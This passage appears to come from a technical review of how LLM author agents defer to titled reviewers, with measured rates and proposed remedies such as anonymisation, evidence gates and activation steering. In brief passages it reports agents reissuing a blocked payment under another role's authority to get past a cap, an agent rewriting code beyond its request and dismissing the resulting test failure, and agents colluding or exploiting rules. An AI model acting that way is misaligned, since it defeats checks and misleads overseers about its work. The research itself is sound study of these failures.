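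Review helps only if the author accepts valid objections more than I/(Vf) times as often as invalid ones. In the example this threshold is 10/9.6, or about 1.04, and the author that sees "senior reviewer" is only slightly above it, at 1.14. If a source disagrees with every answer and a share a of the answers is right, the model has to change wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as right ones, which at 90% accuracy means more than nine times as often. Tang and Lin derive this threshold, which also applied to Xiang and colleagues' rewriting reviewers. Of their nine models, only Claude Opus 4.8 met it with expert-labeled disagreement, and the accuracy of the other eight fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

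In the invented example, where 80% of the author's drafts are right, the threshold would be 4 if the reviewer objected to every draft, even for an author who fixed every wrong one. The example's reviewer objects mostly to wrong drafts, which lowers the threshold to about 1. An author can therefore be fairly trusting when the reviewer is selective, but needs to be good at judging objections when the reviewer is indiscriminate.

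### Review loops without a title

The invented rates can be compared with measured ones. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran a similar loop of solving, reviewing and revising, but did not vary role titles. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and the solver could revise once. Each reviewer saw the same solutions, and a program checked the answers against the known ones.

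| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Changed after rejection | Of those, fixed | Right answers rejected | Changed after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model as the author | 41 of 48 | 32 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 24 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 |

When the model reviewed its own work, the author changed 78% of the wrong answers that the reviewer rejected but only 17% of the right ones. This is a content effect of about 60 points, even though the reviewer had no grand title, and it protected the author from a poor reviewer. The three right answers that the author changed all became wrong. In one case, the reviewer made a confident but mistaken argument about circles through the vertices and other points of a triangle, and the author changed its answer from 17 to 7.

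Tanveer calculates that if the author model had accepted all 18 objections to its right answers, it would have ended with fewer right answers than it started with. A persuasive title could cause this kind of loss, if it has any effect on this model. Tanveer tested only one author model, one round of revision and 100 problems, so the exact rates may not transfer.

Only 28% of the accepted objections from the same model led to a right answer, and 50% of those from gpt-oss-20b, compared with 80% in the invented example. The reviewer may have rejected some wrong answers for bad reasons, and olympiad problems are hard to fix even with good ones. The low rate matters for titles because fewer successful fixes offset the wrongly accepted objections. With f = 0.5 in the invented example, the author that sees "reviewer" gains 1.2 drafts, and the author that sees "senior reviewer" loses 2.2.

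### Accurate reviewers that the author ignores

An author can also err in the opposite direction. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising agents on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In a pipeline, a planner divided the problem, an executor wrote the answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent it back. In a broadcast discussion, three equal peers all had to approve the current answer.

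| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Discussion among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Answer changed after a useful critique | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Useful critiques that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answer changed after a false alarm | 8% | 29% |

The dedicated reviewer was right more often than the discussion's members, but its author accepted only a third of its useful critiques. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline submitted the old one anyway. The discussion reached higher final accuracy even though its members raised more false alarms and accepted more of them. The invented example gives a similar ordering, with the author gaining about 2.4 drafts at the pipeline's yield rates and about 6.1 at the discussion's.

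An official reviewing role did not make the executor defer, but the pipeline and the discussion differ in much more than their labels, so this result doesn't show that titles have no effect. In the discussion, peers could revise the shared answer directly, so part of the 93.5% reflects the rules of the discussion and not a single author's judgement. In the pipeline, Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the executor failed to take in the critique or took it in and gave it less authority than its own reasoning. If the second explanation is right, a title could conceivably help, because the executor's yield rate for valid critiques has plenty of room to rise and the reviewer's warnings are right 86% of the time. The case for a title is strongest when, as here, a selective reviewer is paired with an author that resists critique.

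Requiring the executor to acknowledge the critique in words reduced the share of useful critiques that changed the answer from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. Calling the critic a "senior reviewer" might likewise increase acknowledgment without changing more answers.

### Authors judging verified fixes

Other models accept most good corrections to their own drafts even when no title is attached. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, gave models writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, such as using all capital letters or including a particular name. When a draft broke a constraint, they found a small edit that the program confirmed would fix it without breaking any others. The model that wrote the draft then decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit, and a model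 from another family made the same decision in a fresh conversation.

Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes to their own drafts, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of authorship. The difference is also hard to interpret for individual models, because fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on which model families judged the fixes.

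The author agents accepted about 85% of valid corrections, so giving the reviewer a title could raise that rate by 15 points at most. If they normally reject most invalid corrections, a title could raise acceptance of those by much more, making the potential harm greater than the potential benefit. Guey and Bougault didn't measure that harm because every correction in their main test was valid. In an early pilot, they looked for edits that broke another constraint and found none.

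In 38 of the 39 cases where an author model rejected a verified fix, it cited a flaw in the edit, such as adding the required name to a limerick but spoiling the rhyme. In the other case, it simply preferred the original. The models appear to have judged the content, and some of their complaints may have been fair, since the program checked the constraints and not the quality of the poem. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of how it decided, and accepting or rejecting a ready-made edit is easier than responding to an objection in a review.

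### When a fair objection leads to a broken draft

In the invented example, only invalid objections break correct drafts. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) shows that a reasonable objection can also break one. Imbue, an AI company, used one agent to write code, another to review it and a third to address the comments, on real programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. In a controlled experiment on 15 tasks where the code already passed every test, the reviewer raised issues on 8. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned genuine problems or possible edge cases. After the third agent addressed the comments, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed.

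Imbue describes a similar failure. Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser read colours, and the reviewer asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. Claude Sonnet, which handled the review, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding arithmetic without being asked. A test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes. The request for tests was fair, so preventing the damage required better judgement about how much to change, rather than about the objection itself.

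This complicates the two-by-two experiment. Counting every objection to passing code as invalid would wrongly record a fair request for tests as one the author should have refused. The experimenter has to judge the objection and the draft separately, and measure how far the author's changes go beyond the request. The "senior reviewer" title might lead the author to make larger changes as well as accept more objections, and yield rates would miss the larger changes. One regression in 15 tasks is too little data to estimate a rate, and Imbue's third agent was not revising its own code.

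### Expertise that shows in the text

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies "perceived expertise" but explicitly excludes titles. One agent read the opinions of five peers and then chose an answer to a question with a known solution. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Ko and colleagues varied expertise by changing the model that wrote the wrong arguments. The expertise was real in the sense that larger models wrote the arguments, and the deciding agent could perceive it only in the text.

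Larger models made more persuasive opponents. When three peers arguing for wrong answers ran on Qwen2.5 14B instead of Qwen2.5 7B, the deciding agent's accuracy fell further. Its accuracy recovered when it ran on the 14B model and faced 7B opponents. Greater capability would normally make a reviewer's objections more accurate, but it also made the reviewer's mistakes harder to reject. A strong reviewer can therefore mislead an author agent even without a title.

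Another part of the study comes closer to testing a stated title. The misleading peers emphasised their own experience and expertise in their arguments. When the deciding agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, this didn't lower accuracy beyond the effect of three agreeing peers, and sometimes accuracy rose slightly. On Qwen2.5 14B, it lowered accuracy in every group of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. It also lowered accuracy on questions about social stereotypes, but only when the text didn't settle the answer. That pattern fits the Bayesian account, in which claims of expertise should matter most when the evidence is thin. But asking a model to stress its credentials changes the whole argument, so the drop can't be attributed to the claim of expertise alone. The misleading peers were also always wrong by design, so the study doesn't show how claims of expertise affect the agent when the critique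 is valid.

### Convincing content that is wrong

An author that ignores titles may still respond to how an argument looks rather than whether it holds. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as a customer retention rate. One source supported its estimate with statistics and a description of its method. In some versions the statistics were impossible, for example a margin of error far too small for a sample of 2,400 people.

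Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources (0) toward the one with the statistics (1). When that source stood alone, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 0.67 of the way for impossible statistics and 0.68 for valid ones, while GPT-5.4 moved 0.48 and 0.58. The models could usually recognise the flaw when asked to review the claim by itself. In that setting, all the Claude models and GPT-5.4 spotted the impossible margin of error every time, though they were much worse at spotting some other errors. In one thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the margin was suspiciously narrow but still gave the source significant weight.

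Although the thread is not a review and the model had no draft to protect, the finding affects how to interpret a content effect. A model that accepts valid objections more often than invalid ones may prefer objections with figures and a method, which good objections tend to have. Ma and colleagues' reviewers rarely published a false cause once they had opened a record, but those records were genuine. If an invalid objection from a "senior reviewer" quoted a benchmark that nobody had run, the author might accept it because of the number, and the experimenter might attribute the acceptance to the title. A fair two-by-two test therefore needs invalid objections that look as well supported as the valid ones.

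## Ways to reduce deference to titles

The most direct way to stop an author agent from deferring to a reviewer's title is to keep the title out of everything the agent reads. If the program strips "Senior reviewer:" from the objection and the author's instructions don't mention the rank, the label can't affect the author directly. Researchers have tested a similar step in debates, and others have tested required evidence checks, changes to a model's internal state and different prompt wording. None of these tests involved an author agent answering a titled reviewer, so the results only partly apply here.

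### Removing the sender from the message

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates among five copies of one model. Each copy answers a question, reads one other copy's answer, and answers again. The standard prompt introduces the copy's own earlier answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and presents the other answer as another agent's opinion. The anonymised prompt puts the two answers in random order, labels them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", and doesn't reveal who wrote which.

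Choi, Zhu and Li measured what agents did after a disagreement. Conformity is the probability that an agent switches to the answer its peer gave in the previous round, and obstinacy is the probability that it repeats its own:

$$\text{Conformity} = P(\text{new answer} = b \mid a \neq b)$$

$$\text{Obstinacy} = P(\text{new answer} = a \mid a \neq b)$$

Here a is the agent's own previous answer and b is its peer's. The two probabilities can add up to less than one because the agent may choose a third answer.

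In their mathematical model, an agent holds some belief α in each possible answer, and reading an answer adds a weight w that depends on who gave it. The gap between conformity and obstinacy then has two parts:

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer's answer}} - \alpha_{\text{own answer}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total weight}}$$

The first bracket reflects what the agent already believed, and the second reflects the labels alone. Without labels the two weights are equal, so the second bracket is zero. Among identical agents the first bracket averages to zero, so the gap should be close to zero once the prompt is anonymous. The table shows the results on medical exam questions from MMLU.

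| Model | Conformity and obstinacy, labeled | Conformity and obstinacy, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54.3%, 39.2% | 39.2%, 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4%, 48.6% | 40.8%, 47.5% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9%, 27.4% | 49.8%, 47.1% |
| Qwen-32B | 80.0%, 19.2% | 51.2%, 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8%, 38.2% | 50.9%, 47.3% |

Across the five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations. With an anonymous prompt, an agent cannot tell its own answer from an identical copy's, so any gap that remains is probably due to chance. These gaps reach 16 points, and nine of the 20 label effects are smaller than that, including all four for Mistral-7B.

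The labels may not explain the whole change either. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer last and then asks the agent to consider "these agents' opinions", which most naturally means the peer's. The anonymised prompt randomises the order and makes the same instruction refer to both answers. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen models, which also had the largest effects here, tend to follow whichever instruction comes later. Randomising the order in both versions would separate the two explanations.

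Choi, Zhu and Li also tracked two rates that closely resemble the yield rates for invalid and valid objections. Subversion is how often a right agent becomes wrong after reading a peer's wrong answer, and correction is how often a wrong agent becomes right after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, anonymising cut subversion by 64.3%, but it also cut correction by 14.9%.

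Even so, the accuracy of the debates barely changed. Choi, Zhu and Li argue that this is expected, because hiding names adds no new evidence. The design of a debate may also contribute. Among identical agents, about as many hold a right answer against a wrong peer as hold a wrong answer against a right peer, so if every agent copied its peer, the number of right answers would stay about the same. In a review loop, only the author's draft changes, so the same drop in subversion could matter more.

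They also looked at five cases in which Llama-8B kept a correct answer in the standard debate but lost it in the anonymous one. In four of these, the agent gave all the answers equal weight and settled on a wrong one. They chose only cases that went wrong, so we can't tell how common this is.

The experiment hid the labels "self" and "peer" and didn't test ranks. Removing a rank should stop its direct effect, because the author never sees it, but the experiment doesn't measure how many drafts this would save. The program would also have to remove the title wherever the reviewer mentions it in the objection. In loops with several rounds, it should do this every round, since the label effect grew in the second round of debate.

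A developer also has to decide whether to hide who wrote the draft. Batra and colleagues found that labeling text "own" made models favor it, but agents in these debates more often moved toward the peer's position. The prompts differ too much to tell which result would hold for an author agent. It is safer to remove the reviewer's title first and test separately whether marking the draft as the author's own helps.

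### Requiring evidence before a change takes effect

A program can also let the author read the title but keep a claim from taking effect until somebody has checked it. In the vendor-blaming scenario, nearly all the false reports came from agents that had skipped the records. Ma and colleagues tested a workflow that doesn't let agents skip them.

Three agents designed the repair. One read the log of a failed episode and identified what had gone wrong, a second rewrote the workflow, and a third reviewed the new code. The third agent approved the repair after four rounds, more than any of the other four repaired scenarios needed.

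In the new workflow, the report writer must submit each statement with the records that support it. The program rejects citations that are out of date, duplicated, or taken from another agent or incident. A separate evidence checker, which does not receive the writer's claim to authority, then assesses the proposed cause. It considers whether the cause came before the outage, how it could have led to the outage, what happened when engineers intervened or reversed the change, and whether the records rule out other causes. If the evidence is sufficient, the program lets the writer fill in that one field; otherwise the field stays blank.

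Ma and colleagues ran the repaired workflow 20 times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The writer completed both required fields, the root cause and the executive summary, in all 20 runs, and no report blamed the vendor. The 95% interval for the rate of false reports is 0 to 16%.

This is weak evidence that the check reduced deference. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the ten models in the main authority experiment, so there is no baseline rate for comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, did not need the check to resist the VP, so testing the check on a model that often gave in, such as Grok 4.20 Reasoning, would have been more informative.

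The completed fields are better evidence, because a check that blocked every report would also prevent false ones. Audits of the repaired scenario flagged operational failures in 8 of 20 runs, and the most prominent was an evidence gate that stopped a well-supported report. Ma and colleagues say the evidence cross-check solves this problem, but the reporter was wrong in every run, so the test can't show whether the check would let a powerful reporter's true claim through.

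In a review loop, the program could require the reviewer to supply an input on which the draft fails. For the off-by-one objection to the median function, the reviewer might supply the list 1, 2, 3. The function correctly returns 2, so the program would discard the objection regardless of the reviewer's title. For the valid objection, the reviewer could supply the list 1, 2, 3, 4, on which the function fails, and the program would send the objection and the list to the author.

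A strict gate that requires a failing input would block many useful objections, such as a comment that a variable name is misleading or that a design will be hard to extend. A developer could apply the gate only to claims about what the code does and leave the rest to the author's judgement.

Agents can also get around a gate. In another scenario, service agents had together paid a customer more than the company allowed. After the repair, the program checked each payment against the customer's running total, and no run exceeded the cap. But auditors found that after the finance agent rejected a payment, agents reissued it under the authority of another role, which could approve its own requests. A reviewer whose objection fails the check could similarly persuade a colleague to make the change.

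### Steering the model's internal activations

Mammen and colleagues tried to reduce deference with activation steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed pattern of numbers in a model's internal activations while it runs.

To find the pattern, they wrote four versions of a correct answer to each of about 90 questions in mathematics, medicine and law. Each version imitated the style of one rank, from a high-school student to a professor in the case of mathematics, and none mentioned the rank. They ran the highest-ranking and lowest-ranking versions through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. For mathematics, the steering vector at layer l is the difference between the two averages:

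$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_l^{\text{prof}(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_l^{\text{hs}(i)}$$

Here a is the activation for the i-th professor-style or high-schooler-style text, and N is the number of texts. Mammen and colleagues then subtracted the vector while the model answered questions that came with a misleading expert endorsement. The model relied less on the endorsement and answered more accurately. Adding the vector instead made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive.

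The effect was largest in the middle layers, which fits Batra and colleagues' finding that later tokens have already absorbed the description of a source by about the middle of the network. However, Mammen and colleagues did not compare the layers systematically. The size of the benefit is also unclear, because they chart the regained accuracy without giving numbers and describe the method as "neutralizing" the bias in one place and reducing it in another.

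They report that steering has little effect on baseline accuracy, measured on questions without an endorsement. A more relevant drawback is that steering could remove much of the accuracy gained from experts' correct endorsements. The charts don't show this loss because they cover only incorrect endorsements. Steering might likewise make an author agent yield less often to valid objections.

The vector came from writing style but also weakened the effect of a written title, so models may represent a professor's prose and a professor's title in similar ways. If so, deleting the title from a review would leave part of its effect in place whenever the reviewer writes like an expert. Professor-style answers probably also differ from high-schooler-style ones in confidence and technical depth, so the vector may make a model less responsive to all confident, technical arguments, including good ones.

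Steering also requires access to the model's internal activations, which developers have with open-weight models but usually not with models offered only through an online service.

### Rewording the prompts

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. The developer could tell the author to check each objection against the draft and disregard who sent it, or describe the reviewer by its duties instead of its rank. For example, "You test the function on empty, even-length and odd-length lists and report only cases that fail" could replace "You are a senior reviewer".

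In a peer-review test, Xie and colleagues gave chairs either a prompt with only their title and task or a longer one that also listed their duties. Listing the duties made chairs less likely to follow a majority of vague reviews, but they also agreed somewhat less with a well-argued majority. Both effects varied a lot between models, as the table shows.

| Model | Followed vague majority, title only | Followed vague majority, title and duties | Followed well-argued majority, title only | Followed well-argued majority, title and duties |
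|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 99% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% | 97% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 97% | 83% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% | 97% | 86% |

GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved most and lost nothing. The three GPT-5.6 models followed both good and bad majorities less often, and their agreement with the well-argued majority fell by 10 to 15 points. Claude Opus 5 had little to gain and lost 6 points. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore measure how often the model yields to valid objections as well as invalid ones.

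The duties also made some judges more likely to contradict a lawyer. In the Supreme Court test, the share of rulings that named and corrected the planted false fact rose from 9% to 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did not change.

The same wording can work much better in one harness (the software that runs the agent and gives it tools) than in another. Xie and colleagues reran two of the models on a set of hard cases in a different harness. Their overall score, from 0 to 1, averages how well an agent weighs reviews, checks facts and passes on witnesses' caveats. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the duties raised this score by 0.26 in DeepSeek's own harness but by only 0.02 in the one used for the main experiment.

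These agents were seniors reading their subordinates' work, whereas an author agent reads comments from a reviewer who appears to rank above it. Both prompts also included the title, so the experiment supports giving agents explicit duties but doesn't test replacing a title with duties.

Simple warnings have a weaker record. Huang and colleagues reminded the agents in their clinical pipeline that authorities can be wrong, but the agents still deferred. In other experiments, they told agents to behave fairly or not to collude, but the agents often kept exploiting the rules when they benefited and nothing stopped them. That result may not apply to an author agent, which gains nothing by deferring. Tang and Lin told their models to use only the excerpt when they reconsidered, but an expert label still swayed several of them.

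Telling the model to disregard the sender leaves the sender's title in the prompt, so it works only if the model follows the instruction. Removing the title avoids that dependence, so a developer who can remove it has little reason to use the instruction instead.

### When to keep the title

Hiding a title loses information if the title reflects real skill. Choi, Zhu and Li acknowledge this and say that they don't aim to remove every sign of identity. To test whether anonymising would stop agents from making use of an expert, they gave one agent in the debate the persona of a doctor and another that of a general assistant. On medical questions, agents adopted the doctor's answer after 52% of disagreements in the standard debate and 35% in the anonymous one. The rate for the assistant's answer fell from 64% to 43%, so both rates fell by about a third.

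This is weak evidence about the value of a title. The doctor and the assistant were each right about 80% of the time when working alone, so there was no extra expertise to lose. The standard prompt also has no place for a peer's persona, so the other agents probably never saw the word "doctor". The samples may be tiny too, since the rates match fractions such as 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14.

The two invented reviewers from the previous section show how a title could help or hurt. For every 100 drafts, the ordinary reviewer objects to 12 wrong drafts and 10 right ones, and the better reviewer objects to 16 wrong drafts and 4 right ones. Half of the accepted valid objections lead to a fix, and every accepted invalid objection breaks the draft. If the author cannot check the objections or tell the reviewers apart, accepting every objection fixes 14 drafts and breaks 14. If the better reviewer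 has the title "senior reviewer" and the author accepts only that reviewer's objections, the author fixes 8 drafts and breaks 4. But if the developer gives the title to the ordinary reviewer by mistake, the same policy fixes 6 and breaks 10.

A reviewer's title is worth keeping when the developer has measured the reviewers on the same kind of work, the better one has the title, and the author can't easily check the objections itself. If the author can run a test, the title adds little. If both reviewers run on the same model with different prompts, the developer should assume they are equally good until a measurement shows otherwise.

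A developer who has measured how often a reviewer is right could give the author that figure instead of a title. "This reviewer's objections to similar code were right in 16 of 20 cases" is more specific than "senior reviewer", and Batra and colleagues found that a track record influenced models more than a professor's title did. The developer would need to update the figure whenever the model, the prompt or the type of task changes. Or the program can use the figure without showing it to the author, by sending hard drafts to the better reviewer or by passing on only the objections of reviewers with a good record.

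Titles can also show the author who has the right to decide. Suppose a product manager agent wants the median function to be called `middle_value`. No test can show that this name is wrong, and the author should probably comply even if it prefers another. The author needs to know that the product manager decides on names, and the prompt can state that directly. A general rank such as "senior" could lead the author to defer on the arithmetic as well.
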